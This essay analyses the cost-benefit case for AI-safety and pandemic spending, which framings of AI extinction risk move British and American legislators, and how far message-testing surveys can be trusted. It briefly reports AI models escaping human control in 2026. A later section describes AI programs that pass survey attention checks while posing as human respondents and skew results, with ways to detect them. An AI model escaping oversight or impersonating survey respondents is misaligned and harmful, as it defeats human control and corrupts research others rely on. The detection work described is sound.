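The package passes the cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley chose unfavourable figures at nearly every step. It still passes if we count only Americans alive in 2025, who would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, a benefit of about $517 billion. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

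Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and almost all the rest is for preventing pandemics. This is the weakest point for advocates of AI safety, because the calculation could be right about the package even if the AI research achieved nothing. On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000, but the calculation doesn't show that it would do so.

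### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley reply that forecasters can still use near misses, statistical models and trends in technology, and that the estimates needn't be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. To defend the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that differ only in what we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim clearer but doesn't provide evidence that it is true.

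Officials have better evidence for pandemics than for AI. Economists estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has no such record, so officials would have to rely much more on expert judgement.

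An agency can get around part of this problem by calculating the benefit a rule needs to break even. Suppose the testing law cost the United States $50 billion a year in delayed products and paperwork. At $13 million a life, the law would break even if each year of tests lowered the chance of all Americans dying by about one in 88,000. An official who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade might easily accept that the tests would lower the risk by that much.

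But such a low threshold is also a weakness. Anyone who claimed that another technology had a tiny chance of killing everyone could use the same calculation to demand billions of dollars. Officials would need some evidence that the tests would catch dangerous systems, and the number of lives at stake isn't evidence of that.

Another objection is that researchers usually estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around one in 10,000, and these estimates may not hold for larger risks. Someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk may not have $13,000 to avoid one ten times larger, yet the $4.4 trillion figure is right only if Americans, including children, would pay an average of about $13,000 each. The calculation that gave benefits of 20 times the costs has the same problem, because it values the package at about $24,000 per American, or nearly $100,000 for a family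 of four.

The cautious version is easier to defend. In it, the package is worth about $2,000 a person and costs about $1,200 a person over ten years. When Shulman and Thornley instead count each year of healthy life saved as worth $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, only just more than the cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, which analysts still often cite, the whole package would fail, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would pass. Their case for spending more is therefore plausible, but the enormous ratios aren't reliable.

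Passing the test doesn't guarantee funding either, because a government can't fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs. Officials have to compare it with other uses of the money. Shulman and Thornley say the package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules. They estimate that it would cost about $2.2 million per expected life saved, before discounting, which is well below what the Department of Transportation would pay. That supports moving money towards preventing catastrophes, if the estimated reduction in risk is roughly right.

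### What is left for longtermism?

Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on the long-future argument because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth that sacrifice. A government that took this seriously might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would vote it out.

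Some appeals to later generations don't go that far. Someone may feel that it would be especially terrible for one generation to end human history, and want the government to spend somewhat more than usual to prevent it. But an official can't tell from this whether "somewhat more" means $1 billion or $1 trillion, while cost-benefit analysis at least sets a limit on spending.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that funding every measure that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. That is plausible if the cheapest measures achieve most of the possible reduction in risk, as vaccines and monitoring might for pandemics. It is less certain for AI, because safety might require many years without more powerful systems. People alive today would then lose medical and economic benefits, and an analysis limited to their interests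 might justify a shorter delay than a longtermist would want.

They therefore advise longtermists to use standard cost-benefit analysis when they propose policies to governments. Advocates shouldn't count the benefits to trillions of future people and then compare the total with a threshold meant for saving present lives. If governments accepted such calculations, they would spend more than most citizens would tolerate.

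Longtermists can still try to persuade citizens to pay for things that mainly help future generations. The best example is a refuge from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation. Suppose one costs $1 billion, holds 5,000 people and has a 0.1% chance of being needed. It would save five lives in expectation, worth $65 million, which is far below its cost, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a campaign about humanity's long future persuaded 340 million Americans to value the refuge at $3 each, the total would cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley think the government should then build it.

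## What persuades legislators and officials?

A safety measure that passes a cost-benefit test can still fail if no politician has a reason to push for it. British and American politicians who argued for action on AI in 2025 and 2026 raised national security more often than extinction, although more than 100 British legislators signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Hardly any politicians mentioned future generations, but few advocates seem to have asked them to.

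### What do politicians gain by preventing a disaster?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared natural disasters, government spending and election results in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. Doubling relief payments before an election raised that party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Yet they estimate that each dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of damage. A president could therefore gain more votes by paying for relief than by preventing the damage.

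If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive disaster relief or to vote. So a politician who supports the testing law can win credit only for prevention, and if the tests work, voters will never see the disaster that was prevented.

Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience with disasters. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) ran an experiment on how the timing of a policy's benefits affects support for it. People valued delayed benefits less, mostly because they doubted that the benefits would arrive. They thought the policy might not work over such a long time or later politicians might abandon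 it. There was little evidence that they were impatient.

Someone with those doubts about the testing law would want to know whether the tests can catch a dangerous system and what would stop the next government from repealing the law. Neither framing provides that information. The long-future framing may increase the doubts, because the benefits it describes depend on many more governments keeping the law.

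Politicians' choices seem to depend on what they believe about voters. For *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (2023), Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians over three years and gave them a decision that traded short-term costs against long-term benefits. Politicians' beliefs about whether voters focus on the short or the long term strongly predicted their choices. Changes in the short-term cost also affected what they chose, but Sheffer and colleagues found no evidence that a close election did.

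This gives advocates an opportunity, because politicians can be wrong about voters. According to King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters' capabilities*, politicians in several countries expect little of their voters. Law and colleagues found that Americans also underestimate how much their fellow citizens care about later generations. A legislator who makes the same mistake might respond better to a poll than to a moral argument. The survey can't establish this, though, because a politician who prefers quick results may find it convenient to believe that voters do too.

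Politicians are susceptible to framing despite their experience in office. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* describes experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, whose choices about risk depended strongly on how the researchers described the options. The politicians were at least as prone as non-politicians to common errors of judgement, and they weighed the present against the future differently. None of the tasks compared deaths now with the loss of later generations, so the experiments don't show which an advocate should emphasise.

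### What do laws for future generations require?

Some governments have given future generations a formal place in their decisions. The strongest example is the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must consider whether meeting today's needs would make it harder for later generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to reach the objective.

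The commissioner can embarrass a public body but can't overrule it. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to allow a challenge under the Act to a school closure, calling the Act's duty vague and aspirational. Someone who wants to stop a decision for the sake of people in 2100 therefore has little legal basis for a challenge.

Lord Bird, co-founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, tried to extend the idea to the whole United Kingdom. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would have created a UK commissioner and required public bodies to assess how their decisions affect later generations. It did not become law before the parliamentary session ended in 2022.

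The United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, comes closest to the long-future framing because it defines future generations as those that do not yet exist. Governments promised to take these people's interests into account and to manage the risks of new technologies. But a General Assembly declaration isn't a treaty, so states can ignore it without breaking international law. The only firm date it sets is for a meeting to review progress during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2028.

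So politicians don't find talk of future generations embarrassing, at least when the subject is sustainable development and the cost is small. Accepting the argument as a reason to restrict a profitable industry would be a much bigger step.

### What do American local officials think of AI?

The largest survey of officials' opinions on AI covers county, municipal and township politicians in the United States. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

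| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Most of the worries these officials shared were about society as they know it. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer local jobs. 80% wanted stricter data privacy rules, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about the chance of a war between great powers, so a sizable minority had no firm view of AI's largest possible dangers.

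Support for regulation among these officials rose by 18 points in a year when they saw a new technology arrive. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction during the second survey. But the change was larger than almost any message has produced in an experiment, which suggests that events can influence officials more than wording does.

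Democrats and Republicans mostly expected the same harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats supported more of the policies. So convincing a Republican official that AI is dangerous may achieve less than showing that a particular rule fits their view of government. Local officials have little power over AI companies. Only 30% thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so.

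### Will legislators sign a warning about extinction?

ControlAI has tested this more directly than anyone else. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 and asked them to support a public statement. Her colleagues had first shown the statement to several MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez reports in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

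*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, gives a later total of 125 politicians in May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians ControlAI met who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed afterwards. ControlAI had reported a rate of one in three in May 2025, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the later one leaves out people who signed without a meeting.

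The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. It praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, but warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would "compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

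Someone could sign because of any of these parts. A Labour MP might only want the party to keep its promise, and a former defence minister might care mainly about security. The sentence on extinction reports what experts have said, so a cautious politician can sign it without personally predicting anything. The result shows that the word "extinction" doesn't put off every legislator, which is more than the staffers expected, but it doesn't show that the word attracted anyone.

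A campaign's account of its own success is weak evidence. ControlAI chose whom to approach, and people who agree to a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Lgonza, who declares the conflict of interest, belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. Nobody gave other legislators a different pitch for comparison. Readers can check the public list of signatures, but they can't easily check why people signed.

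García Martínez's observations about individual meetings are still useful because few people have had so many. If an adviser just says that AI could cause extinction, a politician asks how, so García Martínez hands over the 2023 statement and lets the politician read the list of signatories. Some suspect that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists with no company to promote have given the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

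Other politicians trust existing safeguards. One thought a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. A staffer found ChatGPT good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". People like these dispute whether the danger is real, so it hardly matters whether an advocate mentions the deaths of people alive today or of future generations.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing by García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier. This fits Kim Witte's account of frightening health messages, in which people are more likely to act on a warning if they believe they can do something about the threat. Legislators can do more than ordinary voters, such as question a minister or propose an amendment.

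### What did members of the House of Lords argue?

Speeches show which arguments politicians are willing to repeat in public. The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, held two short debates on advanced AI in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's transcript (2026) of the debate on 8 January has 12 speeches besides the minister's, and its transcript for 29 January (2026) has 10. The table shows how many of these speeches raised each concern. A warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, prompted the first debate, and the table does not count passing references to it.

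| Concern | 8 January (12 speeches) | 29 January (10 speeches) |
|---|---|---|
| National security, war, cyberattacks or foreign control of technology | 5 | 5 |
| Extinction or the end of all life | 3 | 3 |
| Harm to children | 2 | 0 |
| Later generations | 1 | 1 |
| Lost jobs | 0 | 1 |

The count for security depends partly on judgement, because several other peers mentioned weapons or cyber security without emphasising them. Almost everyone in both debates also worried about losing control of AI, which was the subject of the debates.

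The two references to later generations were very different. Baroness Browning said that, as an older person, she was concerned for "future generations, not just in my own family" but across the world. Her appeal starts with the next generation and then goes further. Lord Strasburger warned that a repressive regime could use AI to keep power "for generations". That outcome would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

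No one in either debate argued that extinction would be worse because later generations would never live. Nor did anyone tell colleagues that they and their families might die, although Strasburger repeated Geoffrey Hinton's joke that it is a good time to be 76. The peers who mentioned extinction mostly cited experts and the odds they gave, without saying why extinction would be bad.

These speeches aren't independent evidence of what persuades politicians. Four of the six peers who raised extinction thanked ControlAI for its support or briefings, so they may have been repeating the argument they had heard most recently. Peers also don't have to win elections, whereas an MP might avoid the word "extinction" for fear of looking foolish in a local newspaper. However, roughly half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were MPs.

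The ministers Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd mentioned neither extinction nor future generations in their replies. On 8 January, Lord Leong described AI as relevant to national security, the economy and public safety, and said that the MI5 warning had not been about "panic or science fiction scenarios". On 29 January, Baroness Lloyd said the government was studying AI that might evade human control, but ended by talking about investment, skills and Britain's competitive position. In July, another minister spoke of "science, productivity and living standards", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

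Ministers hear from different people than backbenchers do. According to lgonza, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. The ministers' emphasis on growth may result from these meetings, or it may be why they took them.

### How did extinction become a matter of national security?

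Advocates rely even more on security in legislation than in speeches. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns openly about extinction, wrote the bill, but it covers systems that could seriously damage "the security of the United Kingdom" by escaping or disabling human authority, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and called for Britain to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

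The UK government refused to support a ban on superintelligent AI but was open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). This is some evidence that ministers find security the easiest argument to act on, though they may have preferred those measures just because they were narrower.

Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign, uses several arguments at once. In an interview with Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese AI and described a "far more existential risk" to the whole world. She wants more investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence, but ministers could easily accept the investment and ignore the guardrails.

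In the United States, arguments about security are usually about competition with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes a Republican who wanted energy for data centres so that the country could stay ahead of China, and a Democrat who attacked the Trump administration for letting China buy American chips. Sobel used security to argue for a ban. Because security can be used to support all three policies, raising it may win a politician's attention without making them more likely to support the testing law. Talk of a race can also make tests look like a handicap.

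In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score the public statements of every member of Congress. It found no substantial comments on AI from 151 members. The author listed 21 who seemed to take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) seriously. Seven of the 21 were only or mainly worried about losing a race with China. The scores are noisy, but the author checked the quotations used in the post.

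Members of Congress who want stricter rules on AI often talk about present harms. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a NOTUS reporter classified the public positions of 256 members and found that nearly 60% of Democrats were critical of AI, while nearly 70% of Republicans were positive. One Democrat spoke of constituents losing their jobs, and another of data-centre costs and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records concerns about government data, fake pornography, military AI and energy use at a House discussion in April. Of the eight members whose remarks it reports, only the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might lead to "our own destruction".

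Larger counts disagree about which concern comes first, largely because they cover different material:

- *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments. Lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1% of the content about threats, which is unsurprising in speeches about work.
- ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Security was the most common kind of risk they addressed, but most of them came from annual defence bills.
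- *Regulating AI* (2026) looked at committees in American states. They raised privacy, overreliance on AI and lost jobs, and discussed the benefits of AI in much more depth than the risks.

None of these counts separates deaths of people alive today from harm to later generations, but they do suggest that a legislator's choice of argument depends partly on the occasion. For example, an amendment to a cyber security bill has to be about security, even if its sponsor is more worried about something else.

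### Did the extinction warning of September 2026 move Congress?

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes his objection to leaving "the future of humanity" to "Big Tech oligarchs". "The future of humanity" could mean the survival of people alive now or humanity's long-term future. His supporters may instead respond to his attack on the rich.

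Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" was much less ambiguous. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that it had startled some lawmakers into paying attention. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already drafting a safety bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* later attributed the bill largely to Coxon's resignation, citing Gold's sources. Gold's article makes a weaker claim, so the warning may only have sped up work that had other causes, including the summer's escapes by AI models.

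The senators also described the danger in their own terms. Cruz wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and Klobuchar wanted "commonsense guardrails". In a letter asking for hearings on the escapes, Representative Greg Casar's office mentioned hospitals and banks before warning of "a much larger catastrophe". A blunt warning of danger to everyone alive may get politicians' attention, and they then look for a threat that government already knows how to handle.

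### Do officials avoid arguments about the long future?

Many advocates believe that warnings about people alive today persuade officials more than appeals to humanity's long future do. Shulman and Thornley advise relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but they base this advice on a prediction about voters, not on evidence of how officials react to the long-future argument.

There is little direct evidence of what persuades legislators and officials. Cost-benefit rules limit what officials can put in an analysis, but not what they believe. Ministers and legislators rarely mention later generations when they discuss AI, but that could be because they dislike the argument, have never heard it, or think security will win more votes. ControlAI's main talking points are expert warnings, loss of control, polls, safety standards in other industries and examples of AI misbehaving, so most of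 the politicians it briefed probably heard little about the long future.

The staffers knew Parliament well, but they were wrong that nobody would sign a statement about extinction. Advocates who are sure that politicians would reject an appeal to future generations could also be wrong, especially since politicians in Wales and at the United Nations have already endorsed such appeals in general terms.

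ControlAI could test whether mentioning future generations persuades more politicians. It would tell every politician it meets that AI could kill everyone alive, and tell a randomly chosen half about the generations who would never live as well. With 160 meetings and about half of the politicians signing, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more between the two groups' signing rates. Detecting a smaller gap would require several times as many meetings.

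## How far can these tests be trusted?

Tests on the public can have thousands of participants, unlike ControlAI's meetings with politicians, but they have other faults. Many record which message people prefer rather than how it affects them, and hardly any check whether an effect lasts. Researchers know how to fix most of these faults, but doing so costs money.

### Are people good judges of what persuades?

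The cheapest way to test a message is to ask people how persuasive it is. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message people rated higher was actually more persuasive in 58% of the pairs, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

People who rate a message as persuasive also tend to show more of the attitudes and behaviour it recommends, with an average correlation of 0.41 in one analysis of 40 results. But this may reflect differences between people more than the effect of the message. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may call an anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit, even if the advert had no effect.

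The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose worried readers rate warning A 9 out of 10 and warning B 8, while unworried readers rate them 4 and 3. After reading A, 80% of worried readers and 30% of unworried readers support the testing law, compared with 85% and 35% after reading B. People who give high ratings are more likely to support the law, yet more people support it after reading B, the lower-rated warning.

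*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a similarly disappointing test of four Covid messages, chosen after people had rated many short messages for persuasiveness. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. This is a reason to doubt rankings based on how much people like a description or which warning they find most compelling, including those by Rethink Priorities and the Seismic Foundation.

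Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning messages at random and asking afterwards about the policy itself. They may not always need to record behaviour, which is expensive to do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. One exception is the climate letter, which raised support for policies but not the number of trees people planted. Researchers can therefore reasonably use support for the testing law to choose between messages, but not to predict how many people will act.

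Experts' intuition can't replace testing. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues asked people to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups did no better than members of the public.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, but all three groups expected larger effects than the researchers observed. Advocates who are sure that one pitch about AI risk works much better than another may also be overestimating the difference.

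### How large are the differences between messages?

Some of the best evidence comes from election campaigns. Fifty-one Democratic and other left-leaning campaign groups hired the company Swayable to test their video adverts in 2018 and 2020. Some people watched an advert, and others watched an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. Everyone then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

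*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 experiments in a complete archive, so campaigns couldn't hide the failures. The experiments covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 people.

| Elections | Average effect of an advert | Typical variation between adverts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
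| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

In the presidential race, an average advert raised support by 0.8 points, and an advert one standard deviation better raised it by 1.1. That difference is tiny for any one viewer, but it could matter in a close election if millions of people see the advert.

Hewitt and colleagues also looked for features that made adverts more effective, such as a negative tone, new facts, an appeal to anger or an ordinary person as the speaker. They found limited evidence at best that any of these helped. The features linked to stronger effects in 2018 were not linked to them in similar races in 2020. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reached a similar conclusion from 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a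 story and whether to stress gains or losses.

The gap between the two framings of AI risk may be equally small. It could also be larger, because most voters already have firm views about the parties but many have barely thought about AI. In either case, the more persuasive framing may change over time. A test from 2022 or 2024 can't show how people react now that they have seen extinction warnings in the headlines.

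### How many people does a test need?

A small difference requires a large sample. If two groups are the same size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the messages' effects, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations:

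n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.1² = 15.68 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570 people per message

If about half of the public supports a law, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. The variation between Swayable's adverts in 2018 was 0.03 standard deviations, and a gap that small would take about 17,400 people per message to detect.

The table applies the formula to some of the tests on AI. It assumes that Hoes and Gilardi's four groups were equal in size.

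| Test | People per message | Smallest difference it could reliably detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, February 2024 | 750 | 0.14 |
| Rethink Priorities' descriptions of causes | 700 | 0.15 |
| Johanna's articles | 300 | 0.23 |
| Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos | 50 | 0.56 |
| Field's passages for experts | 22 | 0.84 |

None of these tests could reliably detect a difference of 0.1. For example, Johanna found no clear difference in support for a regulator among readers of the three articles, but the articles' effects may still have differed by enough to matter to a campaign.

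Small tests can also exaggerate the difference between two messages. If the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations and 300 people read each message, the test has only a 23% chance of detecting it. Any statistically significant difference will be 0.16 or more, which is at least 60% too large. If researchers publish only such results, readers will think the choice of message matters more than it does.

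A test needs fewer people if it asks everyone about the policy before they read anything. If people's answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variation in the second, so about 570 people per message give the same precision as 1,570 without the adjustment. The last two tests in the table included such questions, so they can be somewhat more precise than its figures suggest.

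### Do people say what researchers want to hear?

Asking the same question twice may also create a problem, because it can make a study's purpose obvious. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether participants who know a researcher's hypothesis help to confirm it. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. One was a framing study in which people read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech.

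Mummolo and Peterson found that the results didn't change when participants knew the hypothesis. They then offered some participants money to answer as the hypothesis predicted. The money sometimes made a difference, but on average it still had no detectable effect.

A commenter quoted in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) wondered whether participants weren't paying attention, which would be a less reassuring explanation. If so, they would also ignore much of the message, and the experiment would understate the message's effect on an attentive reader. Still, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by economists, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

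The Existential Risk Observatory's first survey used a weak design, a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates just because the questions made them think about extinction for several minutes.

A control group would answer both times but read something unrelated in between. If its average rose by 2 points, the average effect of the Observatory's articles and videos would be 4.8 points, not 6.8.

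Researchers disagree about whether asking people a question before they read a message can distort their answers afterward, even when the study has a control group. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses influential advice from 2021 to ask both before and after whenever possible. That advice rests on only six experiments, all with volunteers who take many surveys. To be safe, researchers could ask the first question a week earlier, or ask it of only half the participants and see whether the two halves' results differ.

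### Do the effects survive time and opposition?

Most of the tests on AI ended a few minutes after people read the message. Hewitt and colleagues also measured reactions immediately, and expect the adverts to have much smaller effects in a real campaign.

Real audiences also hear from the other side. In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman described experiments in which people read opposing messages about a policy days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the message they read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. The message that does best in an immediate test could therefore end up less persuasive than one that people find less striking but think about for longer.

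A company that dislikes the testing law could agree that AI might kill everyone but argue that the tests wouldn't catch a dangerous system. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review that combines earlier experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. To find out which framing keeps more support after such a reply, researchers could show the company's argument to half of each group before asking about the law.

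Checking for a lasting effect takes many more people than checking for an immediate one. Suppose a message moves support by 0.2 standard deviations at first, and the effect shrinks to 0.1 after a month. About 390 people per group are enough to detect the first effect, but about 1,570 per group have to answer the second survey to detect what remains. If only half of the participants return, researchers have to start with 3,140 per group. If only a quarter return, as in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment, they have to start with 6,280.

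### Who runs the tests?

Many of the organisations that test messages about AI have a stake in the result. In June 2025, before the Seismic Foundation tested any of the 18 messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, its survey in five countries suggested that jobs and relationships were promising themes. Four months later, messages about jobs and children did best. Both findings may well be right, but people who expect a theme to do well may unintentionally write better messages for it.

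When Rethink Priorities published its tests of longtermism, it said the money for them had come through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and then from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had already dropped "Longtermism" from the name of its portfolio, so the results supported a choice the funder had made, though that doesn't show that the funder influenced the results.

Even the research on election adverts has this problem. Several of its co-authors work for Swayable, which sells such tests, and the article suggests that campaigns should spend more than 10% of their advertising budget on experiments. To guard against bias, an agreement let the researchers see every experiment and publish whatever they concluded. Organisations that test messages about AI could make similar agreements. They could also publish their wordings and planned analysis before collecting answers,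 so they couldn't quietly drop a test that gave an unwelcome result.

### Are the participants human?

Online surveys usually pay people a small sum for each response, which gives cheats a reason to use AI. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that could complete surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Completing a survey this way cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

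Such programs can make a false result look real. Westwood gave the program an experiment on whether people are more willing to attack a country if it isn't a democracy, which Mummolo and Peterson had also used. Among Mummolo and Peterson's participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% on a democracy, a gap of 9 points. In the program's answers, support was 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. When Westwood asked the program what the study was for, it usually guessed correctly.

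Suppose the two framings of AI risk work equally well on people, but AI programs answering the survey produce a false gap of 34 points. Researchers will then find a gap of about 2 points if programs make up 6% of the sample, and about 14 points if they make up 41%. This example is deliberately severe. In another experiment that Westwood tried, on attitudes to welfare, the program inflated the effect by only about 3 points.

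In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicious answers on seven platforms. They used five tests, including hidden instructions that only a program would read and checks for unnatural typing. The rate of suspicious answers ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. Some of the suspicious answers probably came from people who pasted text or looked things up, and the samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents from each platform.

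An earlier study had more encouraging results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from another company. Prolific paid for that study and made the detection tool. The two studies also looked for different things. People who take a survey themselves can still have a chatbot write some of their answers, and *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question.

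Rethink Priorities and Hoes and Gilardi ran their tests in 2024 or earlier, when AI programs that can complete surveys were less capable. Newer tests are more at risk from them, including the Seismic Foundation's from October 2025, which drew its participants from five online panels. Surveys about AI may be especially affected, because the programs' answers about AI could differ from people's. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents flagged as suspicious rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did (an average of 2.47 versus 1.04).

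Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to combine several checks and keep changing them, because the only program that evaded all their tests was designed by someone who knew the tests. Researchers can also choose participants themselves, for example by drawing addresses at random. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI threatens these surveys much less than it threatens surveys that anyone can join, and that it poses almost no threat to in-person interviews.

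### Which part of the message made the difference?

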